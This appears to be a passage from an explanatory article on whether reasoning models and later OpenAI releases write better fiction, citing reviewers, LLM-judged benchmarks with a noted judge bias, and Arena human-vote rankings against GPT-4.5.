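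Others were less impressed. In *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, Mills pointed out that every snippet of DeepSeek's fiction that went viral was about AI itself, and concluded that people were excited about the AI, not the writing. Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, described one piece as a cyberpunk mashup that "sounds cool but doesn't actually make sense". The blogger nostalgebraist found that R1 kept reusing the same literary devices, which readers couldn't have noticed from a single viral passage.

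Reasoning models also lead the fiction rankings judged by language models, as GPT-5.4 does on Mazur's benchmark. But there is reason for caution about these rankings. In the DeepSeek and GPT-5 study, an LLM judge combining Llama and Qwen models preferred the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. The researchers had tuned the judge to match human ratings of older stories, and it had done so fairly well. It tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but that can't fully explain its preference, because it chose R1 over V3 in 19 of 20 pairs even though the two models wrote sentences of similar length.

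The judges on the major benchmarks are different models and may not share this bias. But if they do, reasoning models could take the top places in a ranking even if readers saw no improvement over their predecessors.

Arena's ranking is better evidence because people cast the votes, and a reasoning model, Claude Fable 5.2, came first for creative writing there too. So training for reasoning doesn't prevent a model from writing fiction that people prefer to its rivals' fiction. The vote can't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 would have written better without that training.

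### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman set GPT-4.5 as the standard for OpenAI's later models to beat. Several reviewers thought those models wrote better than GPT-5.2 or other recent GPT models, but none of the judgments described here comes from a blind comparison with GPT-4.5.

The first test came in March 2026 with GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI said wrote better than GPT-5.2 Instant, offering one pair of poems as evidence. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT could still sound "stilted or overly literal" in languages such as Japanese and Korean. GPT-5.4 then beat GPT-5.2 on Mazur's benchmark, but the judges were language models and the ranking did not include GPT-4.5.

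The reviewers at Every came closest to the comparison Altman had invited. They thought GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, wrote better than anything else OpenAI had released "since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o". That ranks it above GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but not above GPT-4.5, and the wording may even imply that the older models were still better. The reviewers were also judging writing in general, not fiction alone. Ethan Mollick still saw problems in GPT-5.5's long-form writing, including "weird metaphors" and "overly complex ideas that do not fully pay off", as quoted by 4o4 AI. Readers had found much the same faults in GPT-5 eight months earlier.

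GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Sudowrite wrote in *New AI Model* (2026) that Astra sounded "a bit more human than prior GPTs" in early tests. This is mild praise from a company that was offering the model to its customers, and Sudowrite added that it still had a lot to learn about how Astra handled long fiction. Sudowrite didn't specify which earlier GPTs it meant. If they include GPT-4.5, this is the only one of these judgments that ranks a later model above it.

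Astra passed one accidental blind test. In *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, staff writer Katie Parrott reports that Astra wrote the first draft of Every's review of the model in a single attempt, and that her colleague Dan Shipper thought she had written it. The draft was a product review, so it shows that Astra could imitate a familiar writer's nonfiction but doesn't show whether it could invent a convincing character.

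As of November 22, a few days after GPT-6.2 came out, no OpenAI model was in the top 15 for creative writing in Arena's voter rankings. GPT-4.5 was in 71st place, so later OpenAI models could have met the standard Altman promised and still ranked well below the best models from Anthropic and Google.
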